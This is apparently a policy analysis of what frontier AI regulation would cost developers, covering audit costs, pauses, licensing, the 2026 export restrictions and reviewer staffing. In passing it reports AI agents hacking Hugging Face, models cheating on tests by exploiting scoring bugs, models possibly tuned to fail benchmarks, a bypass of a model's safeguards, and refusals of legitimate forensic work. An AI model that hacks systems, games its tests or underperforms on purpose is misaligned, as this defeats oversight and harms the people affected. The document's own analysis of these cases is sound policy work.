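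The bill text from the U.S. House of Representatives counts security and evaluation as AI spending, so spending more on safety can push a developer over the threshold. A developer with enough revenue and $990 million in AI spending could cross it by spending another $15 million on tests, and would then need a framework and an annual audit. Congress could avoid this by leaving safety spending out of the total.

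The biggest developers could easily afford the programme. Anthropic took in $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). At that pace, the programme's $20 million cost would be about 0.03 percent of a year's revenue.

The FRONTIER Act's ordinary fine of up to $1 million a day looks just as small to such a company. At the annual run rate of $65 billion that Reuters reported for Anthropic in August, daily revenue was about $178 million. At the third-quarter pace, Anthropic would earn back a day's fine in eight minutes. The fine could still persuade it to run the compliance programme, because a year of fines would cost $365 million and the programme costs $20 million. As with Tern, the fine is much less likely to keep a profitable model off the market. (The bill sets the maximum per violation, so a developer with five continuing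 violations could owe $5 million a day.)

A fine that grows with revenue would deal with this better. The EU AI Act's highest fine is €35 million or 7 percent of global revenue, though the EU reserves it for banned uses of AI. Seven percent of Anthropic's $35 billion in revenue for the twelve months to September would be $2.45 billion, or $6.7 million for each day of the year.

### What a day's delay costs

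Tern's 32-day delay held up $320 million in sales. If all the customers went elsewhere, Tern lost the full $320 million. If they all waited and paid 32 days late, Tern lost only the use of the money for that time, which would cost about $2.4 million at 8.5 percent a year. That rate is roughly the return on Anthropic's junior debt, according to thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. An estimate of the delay's cost therefore has to include an assumption about what the customers would do.

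If a new model were delayed, many customers would keep using an older one. The developer would therefore lose only the extra revenue that the new model would have brought in, which is usually much less than the model's total sales. For example, if a new model would have raised Anthropic's revenue of $184 million a day by 10 percent, a month's delay would cost about $550 million in revenue. Anthropic kept 66 cents of each dollar in the first half of 2026 after the costs of serving customers, partner fees and marketing, so the loss after those costs would be about $365 million. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that more than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old, which is over $147 million a day. Treating all of that revenue as lost would overstate the cost of a month's delay, putting it at $4.4 billion.

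That is still a lot of money, and there are reasons to think a long delay would be worse than several short ones. Models earn most of their income while they are new, so if the successor's release date doesn't move, a developer that releases a model a month late permanently loses a month of its best sales. Prices are also falling quickly. Yeni Şafak cites Morningstar data in which the price of AI text processing fell from $17 at the end of 2024 to 50 cents in October 2026, or about 15 percent a month on average. According to Epoch AI, the best open models, which anyone can download, trail closed ones by only about four months, so a four-month delay could use up a closed developer's lead over them.

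Part of the cost of a delay is the business a company loses to its rivals, so a delay costs it less if the law makes them wait too. Yeni Şafak reports that Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" that don't take similar steps. If every developer is delayed, each keeps more of its customers, and the main remaining effect is that customers get a better model later. If a late auditor delays only one company, that company can lose customers to rivals that are still selling.

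### The pauses of 2026

Two of the leading developers stopped some of their own work in 2026, which gives some evidence about delay. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July, the company halted part of its training for two weeks. Mittal (2026), in *Bernie Sanders's AI Pause Grants Big Tech Its Wildest Dreams*, describes this as a pause in model testing. OpenAI's own, more specific account, *Path to Astra* (September 2026), says the company paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) meant to prepare its latest models for deployment. It also kept its largest planned frontier run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Its prospectus later revealed that it had also delayed training a powerful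 new model over security concerns, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026).

Neither company had to stop selling its existing models, so these pauses delayed research but did not immediately reduce sales. Anthropic's accounts give a rough idea of what research time is worth. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that the company spent at least $5.93 billion on computing for training, research and internal use in the first half of the year, or about $33 million a day. If a company of that size stopped all such work for two weeks, about $460 million of computing would sit idle. OpenAI and Anthropic stopped only part of their work, so their pauses would idle less, other things being equal.

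A developer ordered to stop training can use its idle research computers to serve customers. Anthropic treats its computing as a single pool for research and customers, and says that customers want more than it can supply. In the first half of the year it took in $16.29 billion and spent $2.38 billion on computing to serve customers, or nearly $7 of revenue for each dollar spent. If it moved $460 million of idle research computing over to customers, it would recover the money by earning about $1 per dollar, a seventh of that return. Some chips will not suit the new work, and the next model will still be late. Even so, an order that stops training but allows sales is far cheaper for the developer than one that stops sales.

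OpenAI's results also give little sign of immediate damage. Thezvi, who writes a long-running AI newsletter, judges that Anthropic struggled relative to OpenAI and others in the third quarter, when OpenAI paused. The pause could still reduce OpenAI's income later, because a delay in training has that effect only when the next model comes out late. Anthropic's growth slowed sharply, from 145 percent in the second quarter to 45 percent in the third. Thezvi attributes this mainly to weaker models and problems over data retention, and mentions claims that customers use less AI in summer. Anthropic's safety pauses may have contributed a little, but these figures don't isolate their effect.

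Both companies also chose what to stop and when. A regulator might order a halt in the week before a major release, which would be far more expensive than two quiet weeks in August. But companies that pause voluntarily have to worry about rivals that don't. Thezvi concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does.

### Work displaced

Displaced work is the hardest cost to estimate, because companies rarely publish what their engineers would otherwise have done. Suppose a developer moves 25 engineers, each paid $400,000 a year, to urgent security work for six weeks. Their salaries for that period come to about $1.2 million. But Anthropic earned more than $6.6 million per employee over the past year, and at that rate 25 engineers would account for $19 million in revenue in the same period.

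The true cost probably lies between these figures. Salaries understate it if the engineers would otherwise have finished a valuable product. Revenue per employee overstates it, because revenue also depends on the computers, the brand and everybody else's work. The range is wide, but a legislator who uses it will at least not count the cost as zero. Engineers whose salaries are already included in running costs should not be counted again here.

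Restrictions on internal use could be much more disruptive. Financial Express reports that Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the contributions to the company's codebase in September. If a FRONTIER Act emergency order barred a company from using the model that writes most of its code, thousands of employees would have to use an older model or write the code themselves. A drafter can reduce this disruption by letting the developer keep using the model for security fixes, under supervision.

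### Computing contracts during a pause

A developer that stops work still has to pay for most of its computers. According to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* (2026), Anthropic owes at least $111.1 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $31.4 billion to Microsoft over the next seven to ten years, however little it uses. If it spends less with Google than it promised, it must pay the difference. It also has about $161.2 billion in equipment leases linked to Broadcom, most of which it cannot cancel. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's customers, by contrast, can leave at any time.

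Anthropic would save little in a short pause, even on a contract it can cancel. CNA reports that the company can leave most of its agreement with Elon Musk's xAI on 90 days' notice. The agreement has since grown, and Anthropic expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month once it has all the capacity, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). If the notice period is still the same, the company would owe roughly $9 billion at that rate before it could save anything. A provisional order under the FRONTIER Act lasts 45 days, so it would end well before the notice period did.

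The reported totals for Anthropic's commitments keep rising, partly because people count different things. A New York Times tally of up to $807 billion includes agreements that depend on conditions. Anthropic put all its purchase commitments and leases at $895.4 billion in an amended filing, a week after publishing its *Form S-1* (2026), the registration statement for its share sale. Of this, $70 billion falls due within twelve months, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). That $70 billion is the most useful figure for estimating the cost of a pause, and it comes to about $192 million a day, slightly more than Anthropic's daily revenue in the third quarter.

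The cost of a pause is the revenue that the developer loses minus the spending that it avoids. Adding this bill to the lost revenue would count the same money twice, because Anthropic would owe its suppliers with or without a pause. Fixed contracts matter because they leave so little spending to avoid. If Anthropic had to stop all sales for ten days, it would lose about $1.84 billion in revenue. At the ratios of the first half of the year, it would save at most 19 cents per dollar of lost revenue in partner fees and marketing, so the pause would cost at least $1.5 billion. If it could also cancel the computing that serves its customers, the cost would fall to about $1.2 billion, so the fixed contracts add roughly $300 million.

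Whether a developer survives a long halt depends on its cash. Anthropic held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. With no sales and no other expenses, that would cover commitments of $70 billion a year for almost two years. A developer with the same contracts and a tenth of the cash would last about ten weeks. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that slow growth could strain its cash and make it more likely to default under its financing agreements, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

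The very large net losses in the headlines are a poor measure of ability to pay. Anthropic lost $104 billion in the first nine months of 2026, but $94 billion of this was an accounting charge on financing agreements. Its operating loss in the third quarter was $567 million. It could easily afford an audit or a team of evaluators, but a six-month ban on sales would be much harder to bear.

### Do fixed costs protect incumbents?

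Opponents of mandated packages emphasize that a fixed cost burdens a big company less than a small one. The conservative newsletter Amuse on X argues that a firm with $5 billion in revenue can hire people to do the paperwork and keep a scarce assessor on retainer, while a laboratory of 12 engineers cannot, even if its training run is better. Mittal, a former aide to Republican leaders in Congress, makes a similar argument against Bernie Sanders's proposed pause. He expects the largest companies to help write the rules, because regulators rely on their expertise, and to treat compliance as one more item in their legal budgets. He compares this with India's License Raj, a system of permits and quotas that was supposed to restrain big business. He says the big firms hired lawyers and befriended officials, and the rules that protected small producers also kept them small.

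OpenAI's support for the FRONTIER Act's approach has added to the suspicion. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* (2026) reports that a top executive endorsed mandatory outside reviews. That support is weak evidence, since a company might back such a rule because it hurts rivals or because it thinks the rule is sensible.

The sponsors reply that small firms are exempt. In a statement from Rep. Obernolte's office, Representative Scott Franklin says the bill covers only a "handful of companies" and not start-ups. He is mostly right, since under the bill's text a laboratory with 12 engineers would need an audit only after spending $1 billion in three years. Amuse on X concedes that a garage laboratory would not face a licensing board on its first day, so the 12 engineers are a poor example. Mittal's comparison is a stronger argument against the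 permit system he is attacking than against a bill that lets developers release models without permission.

The argument is stronger for a company that has just crossed the lower threshold. It may have only 90 days to publish a framework and retain an auditor. In the illustrative example, its compliance programme takes 4.5 percent of its AI spending, while a company ten times its size pays 0.6 percent for a programme that includes an IVO. The flat fine is also far harsher on the smaller company, since a million dollars is about 22 days of its revenue and eight minutes of Anthropic's. Courts might fine a small firm less than the maximum, but the firm can't plan on that.

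Under a conditional package, a two-month wait for an auditor could hurt such a company far more than the audit fee. If it spends $333 million a year, it spends about $55 million in 60 days, enough to run its $15 million compliance programme for more than three and a half years. The FRONTIER Act would at least let the company release its model while it waits. So a legislator who wants to protect challengers should worry less about trimming the paperwork and more about what happens when an assessor is late. Amuse on X suggests that assessors publish their waiting times, and that developers be able to carry valid evidence from one assessor to another so that they don't repeat a year's work. Both would help. Giving developers longer to comply after they cross the threshold would be even simpler, but it would leave a new frontier developer without an audit for longer.

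The upper threshold matters much less. For a developer that crosses it, an IVO would cost $5 million a year, only about 0.15 percent of its AI spending, so turning away customers to avoid that cost would hardly be worthwhile.

### Open-weight developers

Developers who release their weights for anyone to download save money on security, because the FRONTIER Act requires frameworks to cover the protection of "nonpublic" weights only. But they may have to spend more on testing. They can't take a published model back, or monitor its users and correct mistakes later as a company that keeps its weights can, so they have to consider before release what people might do after removing the safeguards.

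Open-weight developers also tend to have less income to cover the costs, since other companies can run their models without paying them. The Act's revenue test helps them, since a laboratory that gives its models away may never earn enough to leave the bottom tier. The test doesn't help an open-weight team inside a large company such as Meta, because the Act counts the revenue of affiliated companies.

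The obligations of people who modify open models are less clear. Suppose a start-up downloads a model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations and spends $100,000 on fine-tuning it. The definition of a frontier model counts the original training run, and a frontier developer is an entity that "has trained" such a model, so a court could decide that the start-up owes all the reports required of the bottom tier. The sponsors presumably don't intend this. *Defending Compute Thresholds* discusses counting fine-tuning only if it uses more than 15 percent of the original computing, which would solve the problem. For a model that cost $100 million to train, that would mean spending over $15 million, which few small organisations could afford.

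If a package discouraged American companies from publishing weights, people who use those weights would bear part of the burden. Mittal points out that after the Hugging Face attack, researchers turned to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, for the forensic work because Anthropic's models refused to examine the data. He expects American customers to rely more on Chinese models if Washington slows its own developers. Customers could switch, since open models' share of text traffic on Vercel, a platform for software developers, rose from 13 percent in April to more than half in August, according to Yeni Şafak. But Anthropic took nearly two-thirds of the money spent there, so many customers evidently think a closed model is worth paying for.

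## Choosing the approval step and staffing it

In most of the examples so far, the main burden of a safety duty was waiting for someone else to finish a job. How long a developer waits depends on the kind of approval the law requires and on how many qualified people are available to give it.

### From publication to a licence to train

The table lists the kinds of approval from lightest to heaviest. The emergency stop order comes last because it is a power to intervene after the activity has begun, so developers don't have to obtain anything in advance.

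| Step | Who must show what | What happens when the deadline passes | What it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication | The developer publishes its safety plan and test results, but need not convince anyone | The developer pays a fine and keeps operating | Informing outsiders while the rules are new |
| Registration | The developer tells the authority who it is and what it is building | The developer is in breach until it files; the authority has nothing to decide | Finding out who is at the frontier |
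| Outside verification without a veto | The developer opens its records, and the verifier judges its safeguards | A late report does not hold up the model | Risks that experts can judge but no standard defines |
| Timed review | The developer submits the model, and the authority must object in time | The default rule decides | Risks with tests of predictable length |
| Licence to release | The developer must prove that the model is safe enough | The model stays unreleased unless the law provides otherwise | Harm from wide use, where good tests exist |
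| Licence to train | The developer must prove that its security and controls are good enough before the model exists | Training does not start unless the law provides otherwise | Theft, escape and dangerous internal use |
| Emergency stop order | The authority must show that the model is dangerous | The order lapses unless the authority renews it | Dangers that nobody foresaw |

Publication requires very little of the government, but it lets the developer write the plan, report on it and decide what to redact. Khan suggests that developers file an unredacted copy with a regulator and that someone be assigned to settle disputes over redactions.

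Even a registration requirement needs staff to pursue companies that don't comply. Guha and colleagues describe the federal database in which sponsors of American clinical trials must record their results. In one sample, almost 55 percent of trials broke the reporting rules. Officials could fine late sponsors thousands of dollars a day but were reluctant to do so. A frontier AI register would be easier to police because it would have only a handful of entries.

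The FRONTIER Act's IVOs provide outside verification without a veto. An expert can report that a safeguard looks weak without having to prove that it fails a legal test, which is useful in a field with few settled tests. However, the developer may ignore the report.

A timed review makes the developer wait, but only for a fixed period. OpenAI's June blueprint proposes a weak version, in which federal evaluators could recommend changes but not block a release, even if they finished on time. The developer would have to publish the evaluators' findings and its own response. Khan thinks this approach would work for most of the framework but not for catastrophes, because disclosure doesn't stop the release and liability applies only after the damage is done.

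Under a licence to release, inconclusive evidence counts against the developer. This rule is attractive when the possible harm is very large, but the authority needs a standard for judging the evidence. Guha and colleagues draw a comparison with car crash tests, which imitate common road accidents. Nobody can list the common uses of a general-purpose model before its release, so it is hard to choose tests that represent them.

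The law also has to specify when an update changes a model enough to need a new application. Even a bug fix changes the model, and if every change needs a new application, developers will put off fixes, including security fixes. Guha and colleagues note that the US regulator of medical devices has begun to explore plans in which a manufacturer describes its expected changes in advance, so that the first approval covers them. A frontier licence could cover security patches and small improvements in the same way.

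A developer applies for a licence to train before it has a model to test, so it can show only that its security, staff and plans are adequate. This licence guards against theft during training, and it is the only one in the table that covers a model the developer never intends to release.

A regulator can also license the company instead of the model. *What Should Be Done*, a June 2026 essay by a former White House staff member who was about to join OpenAI, argues for regulating the company, partly because a model's weights may one day change every hour and differ for each user. A licence for a particular set of weights would then be out of date almost at once. A company licence would last longer, but a company with excellent procedures may still build a dangerous model, so company licensing would also require some model testing.

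Whichever approval step a drafter chooses, the package will probably also need an emergency stop order, because evaluators can miss problems. The order is a poor substitute for an earlier check when nobody can undo the harm, for example after a developer has published a model's weights.

### Default rules

OpenAI's blueprint treats a missed deadline as permission to release. Khan suggests a time-limited extension instead.

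The right default depends on what the unfinished work might reveal. Suppose a review of Tern's new model reaches its deadline with 30 days of testing left. The model would bring in $10 million a day, so waiting holds up as much as $300 million in sales. Suppose also that the remaining tests have an even chance of catching a flaw that would cause $10 billion in damage. If the chance that the flaw exists is 1 percent, waiting prevents $50 million in expected damage and is not worth it. If the chance is 10 percent, waiting prevents $500 million and is. The two sides balance at 6 percent, or at 0.6 percent if the damage would be $100 billion. (The true balance is probably lower, because some of Tern's lost sales would go to its competitors and so would not be lost to society.)

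A statute can't contain a calculation for every model, but it can set different defaults depending on whether a company can take a release back. If Tern runs the model on its own servers, it can withdraw the model when a late test goes badly, though any damage already done remains. Permission by default is reasonable in that case for all but the gravest risks. If Tern plans to publish the weights, the default should be to wait for approval, because it can't withdraw them later.

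Both defaults encourage delay. When silence means permission, a developer gains by answering questions slowly, so the clock should stop while the authority waits for information. When silence means refusal, officials have little reason to hurry. People will blame an official who approves a model that causes a disaster, but few will notice if a good model arrives four months late. The law can counter official delay by capping the number of extensions, requiring written reasons for each and letting a court order the authority to decide.

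### The case against licensing

When GPT-4 was a state-of-the-art model, Narayanan and Kapoor argued in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* that malicious developers would train models without a licence. The government would have to find them by monitoring data centres, and as training became cheaper, it would have to monitor smaller and smaller customers. Between 2012 and 2019, the cost of training an image classifier to a given standard fell by a factor of 44, halving about every 15 months. They estimated that Falcon, then one of the best open language models, had cost less than $1 million to train on 384 chips over 60 days. They concluded that licensing would gain a few years at most.

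At the image classifiers' rate, a developer could reproduce a $100 million model for $1 million after about eight and a half years. *What Should Be Done* predicts much faster progress and warns that even Mythos, the Anthropic model that alarmed Washington in 2026, will soon take far less computing to match. Epoch AI estimates that open models trail closed ones by about four months. This is a bigger problem for licensing, because a foreign laboratory could publish a comparable model while an American one was still waiting for its licence.

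There are two good replies. The first is that, so far, few organisations can afford to train the most powerful models. Khan counted roughly five frontier developers in June 2026, and a government can keep track of five companies. Narayanan and Kapoor allowed that licensing only these models might be more feasible, though they thought enforcement would still require extraordinary government powers unless every capable developer complied. The second is that if the threshold rises with the frontier, regulators can concentrate on new abilities and stop trying to control older ones, which will spread anyway.

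The other reply is that a delay of a few months can be useful. If a new model is unusually good at finding software flaws, software makers can use the time to fix them. Delay would probably help less against biological weapons, since developing and distributing a vaccine takes longer than issuing a patch.

Narayanan and Kapoor also feared that licensing would leave everyone dependent on a few models. Thousands of applications built on one model share its security flaws, and a job applicant it wrongly rejects at one firm may be rejected at every other firm that uses it. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather have academics, companies and charities build and evaluate advanced models openly. But computing costs already keep most of those groups out of frontier training.

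Guha and colleagues raise more practical objections. They doubt that an agency could recruit enough experts, and they worry that the number of models could overwhelm it. When they wrote, the Hugging Face repository alone held over 120,000 models. A threshold of 10^26 operations excludes nearly all of those, so the number of models is a weaker objection to current US bills than the shortage of experts. They also expect developers to evade the rules. When the US limited exports of powerful chips to China, Nvidia designed slower ones that fell just below the limit. An AI developer could similarly adjust a model to fail a benchmark while keeping the ability it measures.

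### A regulator modelled on aviation

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argued for binding tests and a power to block releases. He accepts part of the case against early regulation. In 2023 and 2024, he writes, nobody knew exactly how the risks would appear or how to test for them, so detailed rules would probably have created pointless work and missed the real dangers. Anthropic therefore supported transparency laws. He thinks its Mythos model has since proved that frontier AI threatens cybersecurity, and he expects biological risks soon and serious risks from autonomous AI not long afterwards.

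He compares frontier models with cars, aeroplanes and drugs, which are very useful but can kill many people if badly designed or operated. He bases his proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration. Developers above a computing threshold would submit their models to qualified outsiders, either a government agency or private organisations under government inspection. These outsiders would test four things: cyber abilities, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release if it found the risk unacceptable. It could use this power only for those four risks, and the law would have to guard against favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

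This is much stricter than OpenAI's blueprint. The comparison with aviation is persuasive about who should bear the burden of proof, since airlines can't fly a new aircraft until testing is finished. It is weaker on the tests themselves, because engineers can say how much load a wing must bear, but loss of control and AI-driven AI research still lack an accepted measure. Khan says that evaluators haven't agreed on methods for cyber and biological abilities either. A sensible first version might let officials block a model on cyber or biological grounds, using a published method, and require only reports on the other two risks until someone knows how to measure them.

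Amodei's essay also leaves room for heavier rules later, if AI comes to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft. Anthropic's later draft bill places a tighter check on official power by having a federal judge decide whether to halt a model. By then, the company had had an unpleasant experience of a halt without a judge's decision.

### The June 2026 restrictions

On 12 June, two days after Amodei's essay appeared, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter barred every foreign national, including the company's own foreign employees, from using two new models: Fable 5, which was on general sale, and Mythos 5, the more powerful model on which Fable 5 was based. Anthropic could not separate American users from foreign ones at that scale, so it switched off both models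 for everyone.

The letter did not explain the danger in detail. Anthropic understood that someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards, and NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) relays a CNN report that it was Amazon. Anthropic said the demonstration had uncovered only a few minor software flaws, which were already known and which other public models could also find. The company argued that applying the same standard to every developer would stop nearly all new releases. Anthropic was not neutral, but outsiders cannot tell who was right without knowing the government's reasons.

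The restrictions soon reached a second company. On 26 June, the government let some trusted American organisations use Anthropic's Mythos 5. The same day, Sam Altman said that OpenAI would at first offer its new GPT-5.6 Sol only to partners approved by the administration, Ghaffary and Eastland reported in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*. He did not object to extensive testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers", according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. The Commerce Department lifted its restrictions on Anthropic on 30 June, and the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, said his staff had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. Neither side said what technical changes had satisfied him.

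A company had to wait for an official to approve its product before selling it, which was in effect a licence to release. But *What Should Be Done* points out that nobody knew the requirements, apparently not even the officials. Without a standard, an official asked to approve a powerful model has strong reason to refuse.

The procedure was also minimal. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau responsible for export controls, told a House committee in July that other departments had not reviewed the letter because this type of letter, unlike an export licence, didn't require it (S&P Global, 2026). When asked who had analysed the risk, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal evaluation office. *What Should Be Done* says that the centre's staff had reportedly been under a stop-work order for much of the preceding crisis. If both accounts are accurate, the government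 made one of its most disruptive decisions about AI with very little help from its own specialists.

Participation was still officially voluntary. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order from earlier in June, opens by rejecting "overly burdensome regulation". It set up a scheme that let developers show the government a model up to 30 days before release. Kessler told the committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools" available if they stayed out of the scheme.

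Months later, developers still had no public standard. Officials finalised a testing framework in August, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that it was still unpublished on 10 September. On 13 October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) said it was still unclear which models the framework covered and who had access to it. That same week, three federal agencies published ten practices for handling incidents. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, these are voluntary and advise developers to start or resume work only when their own leadership is satisfied, so the decision stays with the company.

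These events count against part of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. A single letter took two models offline worldwide, so the government can enforce a licence against a large domestic company that runs its models on servers it controls. The episode offers no evidence that officials could find a secret developer or restrain a foreign one, or that the restriction made anyone safer. Critics quoted by NDTV Profit complained that it gave Chinese open-source developers time to catch up. Guha and colleagues' warnings about standards and expertise now look well founded.

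A statute could easily avoid most of these faults by naming the official who decides, requiring written reasons and a published standard, setting a deadline, and allowing an appeal. The published standard would be the hardest of these to provide.

### A limit that depends on how cheating is scored

GPT-5.6 Sol, the model OpenAI held back in June, shows why. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. METR's June estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol ran from 11 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the model's cheating.

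A model cheats on a test when it gets a passing result without doing the task as intended, for example by exploiting a mistake in the scoring program. The estimated time horizon is about 25 times as long when those attempts count as successes as when they count as failures.

Suppose a law required a licence for any model with a time horizon above 50 hours. OpenAI could have submitted the 11-hour estimate and released the model without a licence, while an official could have used the higher estimate, based on the same attempts by the same model, to block the release.

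Either scoring rule is defensible. A customer who wants to know whether the model can do honest work should count cheating as failure. Someone worried about a model that breaks rules to achieve a goal has reason to count at least some of the cheating as success, since finding the exploit took skill. Counting cheating as failure would also give developers a reason not to train their models to stop cheating, because a lower score would bring lighter duties.

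So a legal limit has to specify the scoring rule as well as the number before anyone sees the results. Guha and colleagues suggest making developers register their tests in advance, including the data and the metrics, as is done for clinical trials. The authority could also require both estimates and apply the limit to the higher one. That would be cautious, but it would sometimes catch a model that scored high only by exploiting a particular scoring program.

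Head Topics' *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void* cites Kapoor, who co-wrote the case against licensing, on a limitation of older tests of AI agents. These tests checked only the final result, such as whether the agent had booked a flight, and missed any mistakes it made along the way. A safety test has to examine the steps too, which takes more of the reviewers' time.

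### How many reviewers

Suppose five developers each submit six models a year for approval, and each review occupies ten people for 60 working days. The thirty reviews would take 18,000 person-days a year. If a reviewer works 220 days a year, the approval office would need about 82 reviewers, plus managers, lawyers and support staff.

At an assumed cost of $300,000 each, 82 reviewers would cost about $25 million a year. The federal evaluation centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), has an annual budget of $10 million, according to the news aggregator Head Topics. That would pay for 33 reviewers, who could do about 12 reviews. Head Topics also reports that the centre has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its assessments. Khan reads the House draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act as implying about $100 million a year,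 which would easily cover the reviewers. She expects it to be harder to match the developers' salaries and build computer systems that can handle classified material.

The second sum concerns waiting. Models don't arrive at regular intervals, and some take longer to review than others, so a queue forms even when the office has enough staff on average. In a simple queue, the average time from submission to decision, in years, is

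1 / (capacity − arrivals),

with both quantities in models per year. An office that can handle 36 models a year and receives 30 takes a sixth of a year on average, or two months. If it receives 34, it takes half a year. A 13 percent increase in submissions has tripled the wait.

The formula assumes that models arrive at random and that a single team reviews them one at a time. A real office would run several reviews at once, and with the figures above each would take at least 60 working days, so the two-month average is not a forecast. Delays would still rise steeply as the office neared full capacity.

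Eighty-two reviewers are therefore too few. They can complete exactly 30 reviews a year, so the backlog would keep growing if 30 models arrived at irregular intervals. Completing 36 a year would take about 98 reviewers. If 34 models arrived each year, the office would need about 109 reviewers to bring the average time back to two months.

Because of the queue, it also matters what happens by default when the office misses a deadline. With a three-month deadline, the same formula implies that the office would be late for about 22 percent of models at 30 arrivals a year and 61 percent at 34, assuming it still finished the late reviews. If a missed deadline counted as approval, about seven models a year would reach the market before their reviews were complete at 30 arrivals, and 21 at 34, whereas if it counted as refusal, those models would wait until their reviews were finished.

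The authority could shorten the queue by hiring more reviewers or by reviewing less. If half of the 30 submissions were modest updates that needed 100 days of work instead of 600, the total would fall to 10,500 days, or the work of about 48 people. The authority would need a clear rule for telling an update from a new model, because developers would try to describe every new model as an update.

Recruitment also creates a conflict of interest. Khan points out that the necessary experience barely exists outside the frontier developers, so the office would have to hire their former employees, many of whom may hope to go back. She recommends that reviewers stay out of cases involving a former employer and wait for a period before joining a company they have reviewed. Those rules would protect the office's independence but make the jobs harder to fill.

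### Choosing and paying the verifiers

Private verifiers would relieve the government of some of this hiring. *What Should Be Done* argues that they could pay more than a government agency, buy computing faster and try continuous audits done partly by AI. Foreign governments might also trust a private body more than an arm of the current US administration. The essay discloses its author's affiliation with Fathom, an organisation that calls such bodies IVOs.

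Khan is not convinced that the private route is necessary. Governments usually license private assessors when there are too many assessments for officials to do, and there are only five developers. Government evaluators could start sooner, would not depend on fees from the companies they assess and could work more easily with classified information. She accepts that a mixture might make sense if the number of models grew. A drafter could have IVOs examine each company's safeguards twice a year and keep the government's scarce experts for tests that require secret knowledge of weapons or hacking. *What Should Be Done* would also allow the national security agencies to run such tests.

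An IVO has a conflict of interest if the developer chooses and pays it. There are only five possible clients, so an IVO that served all of them would lose a fifth of its income by offending one. A rule that the fee may not depend on the result helps only a little, because the developer can still hire a more lenient IVO next time.

Khan mentions two standard remedies, rotation and independent selection. With rotation, each IVO leaves after a fixed term whatever it finds, so it can't lose that client's business by writing a harsh report in its final year. But the developer has to explain its systems to a new team every few years. With independent selection, an agency would assign an IVO from the licensed list, and developers could pay into a common fund so that no IVO billed the company it was judging. That would remove most of the commercial pressure, though an official who disliked a company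 could assign it a hostile reviewer. The agency could prevent this by choosing among qualified IVOs by lot.

The government also has to check the IVOs' work, for instance by repeating a sample of their assessments and withdrawing the licence of any IVO that keeps missing serious problems. Otherwise developers may all choose the most lenient IVO. It also matters who writes the tests, because even an honest IVO can't do much with a test that the developers have made easy. OpenAI's blueprint would have the federal centre develop its methods together with the developers and rely partly on their measurements. Khan accepts that the government needs the developers' expertise but wants it to publish the methods, have outsiders validate them and keep the final say over the text.

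Qualified verifiers are scarce. Khan says a pool of people qualified to audit frontier AI does not meaningfully exist. *What Should Be Done* is more hopeful and names METR, Apollo Research and the AI Underwriting Company among the organisations from which one could grow. If each of five developers needed two assessments a year, and each assessment took the same 600 days of work as a government review, the IVOs would need about 27 people in total. That is a small number, but these people would have to understand frontier models and have no financial stake in a developer, and the government would be trying to hire them for its own reviews. Rotation would require at least two competent IVOs, and probably more. *What Should Be Done* suggests separate bodies for cyber risks, biological risks and AI-driven AI research. This would make recruitment easier, but somebody else would have to combine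 the findings.

Some demand for this work will exist before any federal law. Compulsory annual audits begin in Illinois in 2028, according to Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*. The White House accord should create some demand sooner, because its six signatories have promised to hire an external auditor by the end of December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026). Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, but it was quoting a White House statement. Before setting a start date for compulsory verification, a legislator could ask those auditors how many qualified people they have found.

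## Choosing the financial obligation

Neither the approval steps nor the FRONTIER Act sets aside money for people hurt in an accident. A legislator who wants to add a financial duty can choose from at least six, which serve quite different purposes.

| Instrument | What victims get | Effect on the developer's behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Liability insurance | Up to the policy limit | Potentially strong, if the insurer inspects, sets conditions or charges careless developers more |
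| Posted bond or minimum capital | Up to the amount posted | Some, because the developer's own money is at stake, but nobody inspects |
| Catastrophe bond | Up to the investors' money, if the law directs it to victims | Some, if safer developers pay less |
| Joint liability of the industry | Up to the assets of all developers | Indirect, through pressure from rivals |
| Regulator fee or flat levy | Nothing, unless the law creates a compensation fund | Very little; it mainly raises money |
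| Required share of spending on safety | Nothing | Changes the budget, though not necessarily the risk |

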